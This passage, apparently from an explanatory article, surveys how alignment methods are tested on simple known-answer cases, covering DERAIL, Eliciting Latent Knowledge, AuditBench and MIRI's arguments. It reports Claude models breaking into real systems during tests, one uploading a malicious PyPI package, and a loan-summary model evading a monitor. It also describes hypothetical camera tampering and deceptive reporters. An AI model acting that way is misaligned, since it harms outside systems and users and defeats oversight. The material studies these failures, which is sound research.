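# Testing alignment methods on simple cases where the right answer is known

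## What does it mean to test an alignment method on a case with a known answer?

In a known-answer test, researchers run a method on a case where they already know the correct output. They score the method's output against this correct answer, which they call the ground truth. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, test methods this way for learning what people want, getting a model to report what it knows, and finding behaviour that a model hides. Many of the cases are very simple. Some researchers argue that if a method fails on them, nobody should trust it on a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. Critics answer that a case can be so simple that it leaves out something the method needs.

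In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built EarlyTerm+, an environment with only three states. An agent can go back and forth between two of them until a limit of ten steps, or move to the third, which ends the episode early. The researchers set the reward to +1 in every state. Each further step therefore earns a point, and the best policy is to keep going back and forth until time runs out. They computed an expert that does this and gave recordings of its behaviour, but not the reward, to several learning algorithms.

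One of these algorithms was a version of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a network called a discriminator to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and turns the discriminator's output into a reward for the learner. This version did worse than an agent that picks its actions at random. The true reward was +1, but Freire and colleagues concluded that the learned reward tended to be negative, which made ending the episode look attractive. Many implementations of imitation learning wrongly give the terminal state a value of zero. With *k* steps left, staying is then worth *k* times the learned reward per step and leaving is worth zero, so if the learned reward is even slightly negative, leaving is worth more at every *k*.

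The team also built a mirror image, EarlyTerm-, where every state gives a reward of −1 and the right move is to leave as soon as possible. The same code matched the expert there. Two other implementations of GAIL did the reverse, succeeding in EarlyTerm+ and doing worse than random in EarlyTerm-. In a complicated robotics task, a bias toward long or short episodes could be mistaken for skill, or for lack of it, depending on which the task favours. These environments have only three states and a constant reward, so there are few other possible explanations for a failure.

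### Why frontier models offer no answer key

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had no such ground truth when it tried to explain a series of incidents in 2026. During cybersecurity tests, several Claude models broke into real outside systems, although their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. In its first report, in July, Anthropic accepted this description and said the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise.

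In September Anthropic revised that reading and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's statements. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The gap suggests that the context biased the model's interpretation, but it doesn't establish what the model believed.

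The investigators had several methods, each with a known weakness. A model's written reasoning can omit things, and its answers to follow-up questions change with the wording. Tools that turn a network's internal activations into text can produce false statements, and re-running an edited transcript never quite reproduces the original situation. Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It can't rank the methods by accuracy because there is no separate record of what the model believed. The company's audits before release also gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

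Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that evaluating a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and that the field lacks them. More incidents would not automatically fix this, because it can be unclear why a model behaved as it did. In one of their examples, a model summarising loan applications was rewarded in training for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal something, or it may have acquired a reflex for describing some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues lean towards the reflex but say that only further investigation could tell, so anyone who labels this transcript "deceptive"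 is guessing at the cause. They find similar problems with models that play a deceptive character on request, and with prompts that are meant only to make a model lie but may change what it believes.

### Three tasks and their known answers

Reward learning means inferring what someone wants, as a numerical reward function, from their behaviour or stated preferences. Designers use it because they cannot write down everything that users want, so in ordinary use they have no true reward function to check the result against. In a known-answer test, the experimenter writes the true reward function first and generates the data from it. Freire and colleagues gave the algorithms that learn from demonstrations data from optimal experts. For an algorithm that learns from comparisons, they used the true reward to determine which of two stretches of behaviour was better. Their score measures how much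 of the true reward the learned policy collects, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal. A wrong reward function that produces the right behaviour therefore scores 1, as the biased version of GAIL did in EarlyTerm-.

Methods for getting a model to report what it knows need a different kind of answer key. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system relies on a predictor, a model that learns to forecast what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Suppose that some sequence of actions tampers with the camera so that the video looks fine while a thief takes the diamond. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering in some form. The proposal is to train a reporter, a component that uses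 the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

Researchers who experiment on trained networks often use a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the network's internal activations. According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the more common approach is some variation on asking the model what it thinks.

The known answer is what the predictor represents about the vault. This can differ from what a person would conclude after watching the video, which is why the problem exists. It can also differ from the truth about the vault, since a predictor can be mistaken. A useful test needs a case where the experimenter can distinguish all three.

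In an alignment audit, a person or an AI system investigates a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. The auditor may only talk to the model or may also look at its activations. To test auditors, researchers deliberately train a tendency into a model, called a planted behaviour, and see whether the auditors can find it. For example, in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with planted behaviours and scored an auditing agent's guesses against them. The known answer covers only the planted behaviour, not any others that the model may have picked up from its ordinary training.

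### Three ways to make a case simple

The easiest way to set up a case with a known answer is to imagine it on paper. Christiano and colleagues assume that their predictor only does inference in a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached. The predictor fixes the variables for the first part of the video and for the actions, works out the probabilities of all the others, and reads off the second part of the video. One of the other variables might be "the robber tampers with the camera". Because the researchers invented the predictor, they can say how its contents bear on any question and what an honest reporter should answer. They then ask which reporter a proposed training method would produce. They describe the work as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who looks for a case where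 it might fail. They don't run any code, so the result is an argument about what training could produce, which a critic can dispute.

Building a tiny environment replaces part of that argument with an experiment. The experimenter runs a real learning algorithm in a world small enough to write out in full. Examples include EarlyTerm+ and RiskyPath, a four-state environment from the same suite with a tempting but dangerous shortcut. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) note that computer simulation gives researchers far more control over their experiments than most natural scientists have. In their own small maze, for example, the only reward is 1 at the goal, and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.99. A trained agent that reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps scores about 0.84 to 0.86, and anyone can check from the rules of the maze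 that this is close to the best possible score.

The best-known collection of such cases in alignment research is *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike and colleagues, a set of small grid environments that each illustrate one safety problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents the grids as text to language models, which can do badly or well in them for reasons that have little to do with safety. A model could do badly by mishandling the interface, but nearly all the moves that the models made were valid, so this would not explain bad behaviour. A model that recognises a famous test can also imitate the safe behaviour without working anything out, so the team wanted the models to treat the grids as new. Earlier learning algorithms could not have recognised the test, because they started with no knowledge of the literature.

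The remaining way is to modify a real model so that one fact about it is known. Researchers often call the result a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models with a planted bias about, for instance, race, gender or age, and an auditing agent that tries to identify the bias from conversations and from the models' internal workings. The rest of such a model is as poorly understood as before, and even the one fact needs checking, because training can fail to instil the intended behaviour or instil a slightly different one.

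Across the three approaches, the researcher knows less as the case becomes more realistic. In a case worked out on paper, the researcher stipulates everything, including the predictor's inner workings. In a tiny environment, the researcher knows the world and the reward, but not necessarily what a neural network has learned about them. A modified model is a realistic subject, but the researcher knows only one part of the answer.

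### Degenerate cases, unit tests and positive controls

Mathematicians call a case degenerate when it sits at the limit of a class and is qualitatively simpler than the other members. The standard example is a triangle whose three corners lie on one line, so that it has no area. In alignment research, a degenerate case is one with almost all of the difficulty removed. EarlyTerm+ is a degenerate reward-learning problem because it has no noise, nothing to perceive, and the same reward everywhere. The Bayes-net predictor is degenerate because the researcher has decided how it organises what it represents. With a neural network, nobody knows this, which is the hard part of reading one.

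A case can have a known answer without being degenerate. The main models in AuditBench have 70 billion parameters, and an auditor who searches one for a planted loyalty faces much of the difficulty of a real audit. An argument that rests on extreme simplicity ("if it can't even do this...") is therefore much stronger for EarlyTerm+ than for such a model.

Freire and colleagues compare their tasks to unit tests in software. A unit test runs one small piece of a program in isolation and checks the output against what the programmer expects. It is less realistic than a test of the whole program, but it is fast and reliable, and a failure shows where to look. For the same reason, each of their tasks isolates a single property of an algorithm. The comparison is a little loose, because EarlyTerm+ runs an entire learning algorithm on a trivial problem, which is closer to running a complete sorting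 program on a list with one item. Unit tests also usually give the same result every time, but learning algorithms vary from run to run, so the team averaged over 15 random starting points.

Laboratory scientists have a related practice, the positive control. *RIPOSTE*, a framework for designing laboratory research, describes it as a sample that should give a positive result, alongside a negative control that should give a negative one. For example, *Laser Light-Based Opacitometer ‘Peira LLBO 180’* describes a test for eye irritants on cow corneas. Each experiment includes a known irritant, often pure ethanol, to verify that the corneas respond as they should, and a salt solution to provide a baseline. If the ethanol had no effect, finding no effect from a new shampoo would be little evidence that the shampoo is harmless.

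*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes much the same precaution for an automated judge that scores how misaligned a model's responses are. Before the main experiment, the team gives the judge responses from a published model that other researchers have already made misaligned. If the judge marks fewer than 15% of them as misaligned, the team stops, because the judge could not register the large reduction that the experiment is meant to detect. In the check, the judge marked 24% as misaligned. As a negative control, it also scored 400 responses from an unmodified model and marked none as misaligned.

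The ethanol is as hard to test as the shampoo. Both go onto the same kind of cornea in the same experiment, and the only difference is that the laboratory knows what the ethanol should do. Planted behaviours in real models resemble positive controls in this respect, while three-state environments resemble unit tests. The difference matters when a test fails, because a failed positive control casts doubt on the other results from that experiment, whereas a programmer whose unit test fails looks for a bug in the code.

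### Failing and passing

NIST's *FIPS PUB 140-1*, a US standard for cryptographic equipment that later versions have replaced, used the term "known-answer" test for a check at every power-up. The device runs its algorithm on data whose correct output is already stored and compares the two outputs. It passes if they match; otherwise, it enters an error state and may not encrypt anything until someone clears the fault.

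Alignment researchers have no such rule. If the experimenter has set up the test correctly, a failure shows that the method gives a wrong output on at least one case, while a pass shows only that it gives a right output on that case, possibly for a bad reason. For example, someone who had tried the biased version of GAIL only in EarlyTerm- would have seen expert performance and no sign of the flaw.

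Neither result is about frontier models, so any conclusion about those models needs a further claim. Researchers have proposed one for failed tests and one for passed tests. *AI Safety Gridworlds* presents its environments as "minimal safety checks", because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in them is also unlikely to behave safely in the real world. Freire and colleagues make a logically independent claim about passing, that an algorithm should do well on general tasks if it passes every task in a diagnostic suite that covers a broad enough range of abilities.

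## Why would failure on a simple case count against a method on a frontier model?

Nobody will deploy an agent in a three-state environment, so a failure there is a warning about frontier models only if there is reason to think it would carry over. Much of the argument that it would comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of aligning very capable AI, and from Paul Christiano, first author of the report on eliciting latent knowledge. MIRI used simple cases mainly to find problems that nobody could solve, while Christiano uses them to reject particular methods.

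### Problems that remain when the challenge gets easier

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares explains how the institute chose its research problems. It asked what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, for instance with enormous computing power and an AI that had a very simple goal. From the remaining problems, it kept those that mathematicians could make progress on now, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve anyway, and that nobody could safely hand over to a machine. Soares expected little disagreement about these filters. He thought the controversial claim was that the initial question identifies problems whose solutions will make future systems safer, whatever their design.

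Soares's main example is a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. The programmer can ignore efficiency and doesn't have to specify what people really want. Even so, he argues, nobody would know what program to write.

He contrasts this with a task that brute force does solve: getting a high score from an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A program could treat every possible computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box. It would discard the hypotheses that conflict with its observations, give simpler ones more weight, and choose the answers that the remaining hypotheses predict will score best. It needs only a predicted score from each hypothesis,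 so it never has to look inside one. The diamond-maker has no such score, so it has to look inside its model of the world to find the carbon atoms, and keep finding them after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares knew of no procedure for doing this, however slow.

This example suggests a known-answer test, though it isn't one itself because nobody is testing a particular method. If someone proposes a general method for giving an AI the right goal, a critic can ask how it would work in the case of the Jupiter-sized computer and the diamonds. If the proposer has no answer, they have to explain why the method would work better for people's much messier goals.

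### Poe, Shannon and the chess machine

MIRI's favourite precedent is computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay on the Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton he had seen in Richmond, Virginia. He correctly concluded that it had a human operator. He also tried to prove that no machine could play chess, in a passage that History of Information's *Edgar Allan Poe Explains the Operation of von Kempelen's Turk* reproduces. Poe reasoned that Charles Babbage's calculating engine could do arithmetic with gears because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no particular move follows from a chess position. Even if the machine's moves were fixed, he argued, the opponent's free choices would keep interrupting them.

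In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly. From the current position, the machine considers every legal move, then every reply to each, and so on until every possible game has ended. The games must end because fifty moves without a capture or pawn move make a draw. The machine then works backwards from the wins, losses and draws, assuming each side always picks its best option, and finds out whether it can force a win and how. The opponent's free will makes no difference, because the machine has already considered every reply he could make.

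Nobody could run this program. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a move and a reply give roughly 10<sup>3</sup> possibilities, and a game of 40 moves on each side gives 10<sup>120</sup>. At one variation per microsecond, he wrote, the first move would take over 10<sup>90</sup> years (the correct figure is about 10<sup>106</sup>). He then proposed approximations, such as searching a few moves ahead and estimating which side is ahead by adding up the values of the pieces, with a queen worth 9 and a rook 5. The computer Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, and doing so required further ideas.

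In *Mechanical Turk (example)* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, argues that someone who couldn't solve chess even with infinite computing power definitely can't solve it with less. Someone who does know how to solve it with infinite computing power may still be 47 years from a practical program.

This is close to a truism about programs, because any program that runs on a laptop would also run on a bigger machine. It is less secure as advice about research, because people can arrive at a working system by training networks and keeping whatever performs well, without first having a solution that anyone could have written down. Soares acknowledged this possibility in the discussion under his essay on LessWrong, where he posts as So8res. He imagined asking a programmer from the future how their AI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to describe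 an algorithm, but he allowed that a critic might expect to hear that it was just a big neural net that somebody had trained for a long time. Today's frontier models are much closer to the critic's answer.

The version in Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, holds up better because it concerns confidence. They write that before anyone understood game trees, it would have been hard to justify confidence in a rule of thumb for choosing chess moves. They grant that in many fields the application came before the theory, but claim that certain theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes can be fatal.

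They did not think testing could replace such insights, and cited a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell as an example. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection, had to make an oscillator on a circuit board. It turned the board's printed tracks into a crude radio that picked up and amplified an oscillating signal from nearby computers. A simulation with only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this solution, because nobody would have thought to include radio reception.

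If the argument is about confidence, though, failure on a simple case means only that people lack grounds for trusting the method, which might still work.

### Can more computing power make a problem harder?

Soares's question assumes that unlimited computing power makes the challenge simpler. A commenter on his post, jacob_cannell, disagreed. He argued that with that much power, a designer will naturally have the AI model the world far into the future, where the possibilities branch enormously. The designer must then define what is valuable across all of them, which is close to impossible. He suggested that it might be easier to start with a small model and let the model and the values grow together, as they do in a child.

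Soares replied that having lots of computing power can't make the problem harder, because "you can always just... not use it". Taken literally, this must be right, for the same reason as Yudkowsky's claim about programs.

Another commenter, Kaj_Sotala, then restated the objection in a form that this reply doesn't answer. Assuming limitless computing power might not make the problem harder, but it might lead researchers to look for solutions in the wrong place. He suspected that the diamond puzzle was an example. An agent with infinite computing power can replace all its descriptions of the world with a single model at the level of atoms or below, and it then has to find the diamonds in that model. No real system would have enough computing power to do that. It would switch between several models at different levels of detail, and build the detailed ones to serve goals it already had at the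 higher level. The designer would still have to make sure that "carbon atom" in one model matches the right thing in another. Kaj_Sotala thought this looked like a problem that experimental work would have to solve anyway before anybody could build a general AI.

jacob_cannell later said that he too had meant the difficulty of finding the right algorithm. To simulate an infinite universe, he said, a good solution would need an amount of computation that doesn't depend on the world's size, as in some video games, and thinking about vast computers would only distract from finding it. He also argued that AI relies on approximations, and that the most interesting solutions are often too complex to analyse formally. Soares answered that the builders of expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1970s, could have used the same excuse. They lacked a concept that Judea Pearl and others supplied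 by formalising probabilistic graphical models, which include Bayes nets. According to jacob_cannell, those models replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and neural networks were finally replacing them elsewhere. Developments since 2015 have borne out his view of how capable systems would arrive. It is still an open question whether anyone can make such systems reliable without the missing concepts.

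Soares's own example shows how extra power can create a failure. He made the scoring box indestructible because an exhaustive search would otherwise be very likely to find a plan that breaks the box open and sets the score to its maximum. A weak search might never find such a plan, so the same design can be harmless in a weak system and fail in the idealised one. Soares could reply that real systems are getting stronger, so the idealised failure forecasts theirs, but it is poor evidence about a system that people intend to keep weak.

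Simplifying can also remove too much. In *Unbounded analysis*, Yudkowsky considers an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. If we assume the agent can simulate the successor exactly and check what it will do, the problem becomes trivial. But this requires the agent to be larger than its successor, so the solution is useless for an agent that wants to build something smarter than itself. Yudkowsky regards a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign of this mistake. He recommends stating exactly what the simplification removed and requiring the next solution to handle it.

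A failure on a simple case counts most against a method when the simplification only removes difficulties. EarlyTerm+ nearly meets this condition, although it has an early exit, which many tasks lack. Unlimited computing power is a more doubtful simplification because it creates problems of its own.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano tests proposed training methods on simple cases. He wants to prevent what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether most techniques work depends on detailed facts about what neural networks learn and how they generalise. He wants one that works whatever those facts are, so he rejects a technique as soon as he can tell a plausible story in which it leads to disaster. He put the chance of finding a technique he can't reject this way at 25 to 50%.

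One such story is about training with human feedback and involves the same kind of camera tampering as the diamond vault. People rate predicted videos of each plan's results, and the AI carries out plans that they rate highly. If the AI understands the world better than the raters do, it may find a plan whose predicted video shows a fictional future more attractive than any real one. Christiano doesn't know whether or when this would happen, but he can find no contradiction in the story, which is enough for his purposes.

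The natural fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. Christiano's next story is about knowledge the assistants can't reach. Suppose training finds a model of the world through a search so large that nobody can divide the work into pieces for an assistant. The model can predict what is happening off camera, but the raters still can't find out. He then looks for a third method, and so on.

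Christiano and colleagues present this procedure as a game between a builder and a breaker. A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. In the first round of their report, the strategy is to train a reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence, in the hope that it will also answer the harder ones honestly.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. The details that matter are how the predictor works inside and how the people who label the training data think.
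3. The builder says what the ideal reporter would do in that world. This supplies the known answer.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce. It has to do well on the training questions and answer some of the others dishonestly.
5. The builder may object that the scenario is implausible. The builder can ask for more details and look for an inconsistency among them, or argue that training would find the good reporter after all.

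If the objection succeeds, the breaker has to come up with another test case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. The goal is a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which would then be ready for experiments. A test case that defeats every strategy the builder can think of would also be informative.

To win, the breaker needs a case where the bad reporter's answer is clearly wrong about something concrete, even though the model understands the question and has the information to answer it correctly. For example, suppose a model predicts a normal-looking video because it is about to replace the diamond with a convincing fake. If it then reports that the diamond is still in the room, the case meets these conditions.

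In other respects the rules favour the breaker, who only has to show that training *could* produce the bad reporter. In the first round, the good and bad reporters give identical answers on the whole training set. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says it isn't obvious which one training would find, and counts that as a defeat for the strategy. The paper also concedes that no real predictor will consist of a single tidy procedure such as inference in a Bayes net. But it says the strategy is "not allowed to fail" in the test case, however unlikely the case may be, because the case is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible.

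They give two reasons for being this strict. First, a strategy that works on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon after AI passes that level, perhaps with little warning and no time to develop another, so they want one that works no matter how far people scale up their models. Second, working through simple cases on paper is quick, because a breaker can rule out an idea without waiting for experimental results.

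A reader of Christiano's account asked, in effect, what stops the breaker from winning every time. The breaker can always suppose that the designers overlooked some circumstance, that the model learned a rule that fails there, and that the circumstance then arises. Christiano answered that the breaker's story must explain why following that rule in that circumstance leads to disaster. He keeps adding details until he either finds a contradiction or feels fairly sure that someone could fill in the rest, and he once had to drop one of his own stories because it contradicted itself. He agreed that this takes discretion.

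### Would a messier model be easier to align?

No trained network is as simple as the models in these stories, and many people find the stories unconvincing for that reason. Christiano agrees that trained networks are more complex, but he expects powerful models to do things similar to logical deduction, Bayesian updating and physical modelling, along with much else. A method that can't handle those steps in isolation will still have to handle them inside the larger model.

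He also doubts that a technique that fails on simple cognition will work on complex cognition, and he has not seen any alignment scheme that depends on complexity itself to work. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about their Bayes net predictor. Nothing about such a predictor seems to force a reporter to lie, and they can describe what an honest reporter would do with it. They think it would be strange if the same training produced honest reporters only when the predictor was messy.

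Christiano does mention one way size might help. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have *some* part with a convenient property, such as a neuron whose behaviour people can easily understand, but less likely to have that property in *every* part. His argument is therefore strongest against methods that must account for everything a model does. It is weaker against a monitor that needs only one dependable internal sign of deception, because a large model has more places to find one.

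Christiano's remark about schemes that use complexity is also based on what he had come across by 2021, and a single good counterexample would weaken it. Methods that depend on the model's own abilities are the obvious candidates for a counterexample. He addresses some of them in advance by letting the simple models in his stories be very capable, and he rejects any story that works only because the model is too weak.

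Soares made a related argument in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), replying to anonymous experts whom Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had asked to assess several MIRI papers. Some of the papers studied idealised agents that reason by formal proof. Such an agent has trouble trusting another agent that reasons the same way, because of the limits that Gödel and Löb found on what a formal system can prove about itself. One reviewer doubted that this mattered, since real systems would mostly rely on heuristics. Soares answered that if the heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, they probably won't work too well either.

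Another reviewer thought principled probabilistic reasoning wouldn't meet analogous problems. Soares agreed with most of this, and observed that people more or less manage to trust themselves most of the time. Human reasoning is thus a messy system that gets by where the idealised one gets stuck. The two replies are compatible because the first is qualified with "probably", and an approximation can avoid a flaw in the ideal if it departs from the ideal in the right place. Soares wanted to know what distinguishes reasoning that avoids the flaw from reasoning that doesn't. That is a good reason to study the simple case, but a weaker reason to predict failure from it.

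Christiano concedes that it is more plausible for a method to work on simple cognition and fail on complex cognition than the reverse. This doesn't trouble him, because his procedure would start with simple cases and then move on to complex ones. But it means a method can pass every simple case anyone thinks of and still be useless on a frontier model.

### The logical version

People who say that a failure on a simple case "refutes" a method may have either of two arguments in mind. The first is logical. If the claim is that a method gives the right output in every case of a certain class, then one wrong output on a simple case in that class proves the claim false, however artificial the case is. Similarly, a single map that needed five colours would refute the theorem that four are always enough, even if no real countries were arranged that way.

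The argument refutes only the general claim, which can imply little about any other case. For example, the biased version of GAIL failed in EarlyTerm+ but not in its mirror image. To draw a conclusion about frontier models, we must also assume that the general claim was the only reason to expect the method to succeed there. That is often true of a method that exists only on paper, but less true of one with a record of working on large models.

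The method's designers can respond by narrowing their claim, for example to all predictors except those that do inference in a Bayes net. They would then have to say what feature sets the excluded predictors apart and how they know that a frontier model lacks it. The second part is hard because nobody can yet say in much detail how a frontier model reasons. The logical version of the argument doesn't apply to designers who never made a general claim.

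In the builder and breaker game, a successful breaker refutes the claim that a strategy is *guaranteed* to produce a good reporter. Christiano compares his approach to theoretical computer science, where a single graph on which an algorithm fails is enough to disprove its guarantee. He says a real difference is that nobody can fully specify a story about the world the way a theorist can specify a graph.

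### The inductive version

In the inductive version of the argument, failure on the simple case is evidence that the method will also fail on harder ones. This requires no general claim, only the premise that methods that don't work on frontier models fail the simple test more often than methods that do. Christiano's reasons for thinking that complexity won't help support this premise and suggest that the difference is large.

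How much a failure should change someone's mind can be worked out with Bayes' rule. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that before the test a method has a 0.3 chance of working at the frontier. If it doesn't work there, it has a 0.6 chance of failing the simple test. If it does work there, it has only a 0.05 chance of failing. The chance that it works at the frontier, given that it has failed the test, is then

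(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.015 / 0.435 ≈ 0.03.

Among 1,000 such methods, 300 would work at the frontier, and 15 of those would fail the simple test. Of the 700 that wouldn't work, 420 would fail it. Discarding all 435 failures would therefore lose 15 good methods. Of the 565 that pass, 285 would work at the frontier, so a pass raises a method's chance of working there from 0.3 to about 0.50. The other 280 are the kind that Christiano concedes may exist, which handle the simple case but fail on the complex one.

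The result for a failed test depends heavily on the 0.05, so the table varies only that number.

| Chance that a method which works at the frontier fails the simple test | Chance that it works at the frontier, after a failure | Chance that it works at the frontier, after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If good methods fail the simple test half the time, a failure lowers the chance only from 0.3 to about 0.26, which is hardly enough to justify dropping a method. In the last row, good and bad methods fail equally often, so the result carries no information. People who dispute whether a toy case is "too unrealistic" are often disagreeing about which row it belongs in. A critic who thinks that the test is faulty, or that the method needs abilities the toy model doesn't have, is saying that good methods would often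 fail it.

If the value in the first column were 0, a failure would reduce the chance to 0 as well. That value would be right if any method that works on frontier models had to work on every simpler case too. People who conclude from "it fails on this toy case" that "it will fail on a frontier model" are assuming something close to that, and the logical version of the argument doesn't establish that assumption.

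The starting probability matters too. Someone who had good independent evidence for a method, and gave it a 0.9 chance of working, would still give it about 0.43 after a failure with the original numbers. They could reasonably keep working on the method while looking for the cause, whereas someone who started at 0.3 would probably move on.

Several failures can count for much more than one, but only if they are independent. With the original numbers, a second failure on an unrelated test would lower the chance from 0.03 to about 0.003. Christiano and colleagues report that they tried a number of other simple test cases and that similar counterexamples applied to all of them. If one flaw causes all of those counterexamples, the first made the rest likely, and the chance stays much closer to 0.03.

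## Can reward learning recover a reward that is already known?

Christiano also simplified the problem of working out what people want. In his "easy goal inference problem", a researcher has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The researcher has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open, and he thinks it would still be very hard even if the person made fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

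The table removes most of the practical obstacles, since it already contains every prediction the researcher would need more data to make. If an AI only has to perform as well as the person, it can look up what the person would do. But to do better, it has to depart from the table wherever the person makes a mistake, and the table doesn't show which actions are mistakes. For this reason Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair".

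The most accurate model of a person reproduces all of the person's mistakes, so choosing between models by how well they predict, as researchers usually do, doesn't help here. The problem is solvable in narrow domains, because people act more or less rationally in them and a simple model of their errors is about right. Christiano thinks this can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

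### One set of choices, many possible rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), model a person as a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They explain that the difficulty arises because an observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

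Suppose that someone who can choose between tea and coffee always takes tea. At least three combinations of planner and reward fit:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

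An assistant who orders for this person should order tea if the planner is rational and coffee if it is anti-rational. If the planner is indifferent, either drink will do. All three combinations predict the same choice every time, so watching the person for longer can't show which one is right.

The same problem arises in cases more realistic than an anti-rational planner. Perhaps the person prefers coffee but takes whichever cup is nearer, which happens to be the tea. We could check this by moving the cups. If the person then takes the coffee, they may be careless about what they drink, or they may care more about not reaching. Christiano's table would list their choice for every arrangement of cups, but it would not show which explanation is right.

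Every reward function fits every possible behaviour, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. Acting on a guess can therefore lead to a large loss. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function that fits the evidence gives it at least half of the worst possible loss. For example, suppose the rewards for tea and coffee lie between −1 and 1. The worst possible loss is 2, from ordering a drink worth −1 when the other was worth 1. An assistant that tosses a coin would still lose 1 on average in that situation.

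### Does the simplest explanation help?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists tend to prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them. Any combination that fits the behaviour gives us a program that produces the behaviour by running the planner on the reward function. A few more instructions turn that program into the indifferent combination, where the planner always produces this behaviour and every reward is zero, so the indifferent combination is at most a few instructions longer than the shortest combination that fits. Turning a sensible combination into its opposite takes even fewer changes, because we only need to put a minus sign in front of the planner and another in front of the reward.

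They also argue that the sensible combination is much longer than the shortest one, since it has to describe every human bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This second part is a conjecture, and the argument for it has a gap. Human biases are complicated, but so is the behaviour they produce, and the shortest program for that behaviour might simulate the person's real goals and biases. Even then, the sensible combination would be only a few instructions shorter than its opposite, and the choice of programming language can reverse a difference that small.

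### What an assumption about the planner restores

To make the task feasible, Mindermann and Armstrong propose adding "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observing behaviour can't supply these assumptions. But people often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must share some of them, and a language model may pick up some from human writing.

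For the tea drinker, it is enough to assume that people usually take the better option and choose at random when two options are equally good. This rules out every planner in the table except the rational one. A more specific assumption, "noisy rationality", also lets us estimate the difference in reward. Under this assumption, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(reward). If someone takes tea 88% of the time, its reward exceeds that of coffee by log(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2. If they take it only because it is nearer, this estimate is wrong, and more data will make it more precise without correcting it.

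Behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward even when we know the planner. A theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that it does so only up to a "potential", an arbitrary number φ(s) for each state *s*. We can add

γφ(s′) − φ(s)

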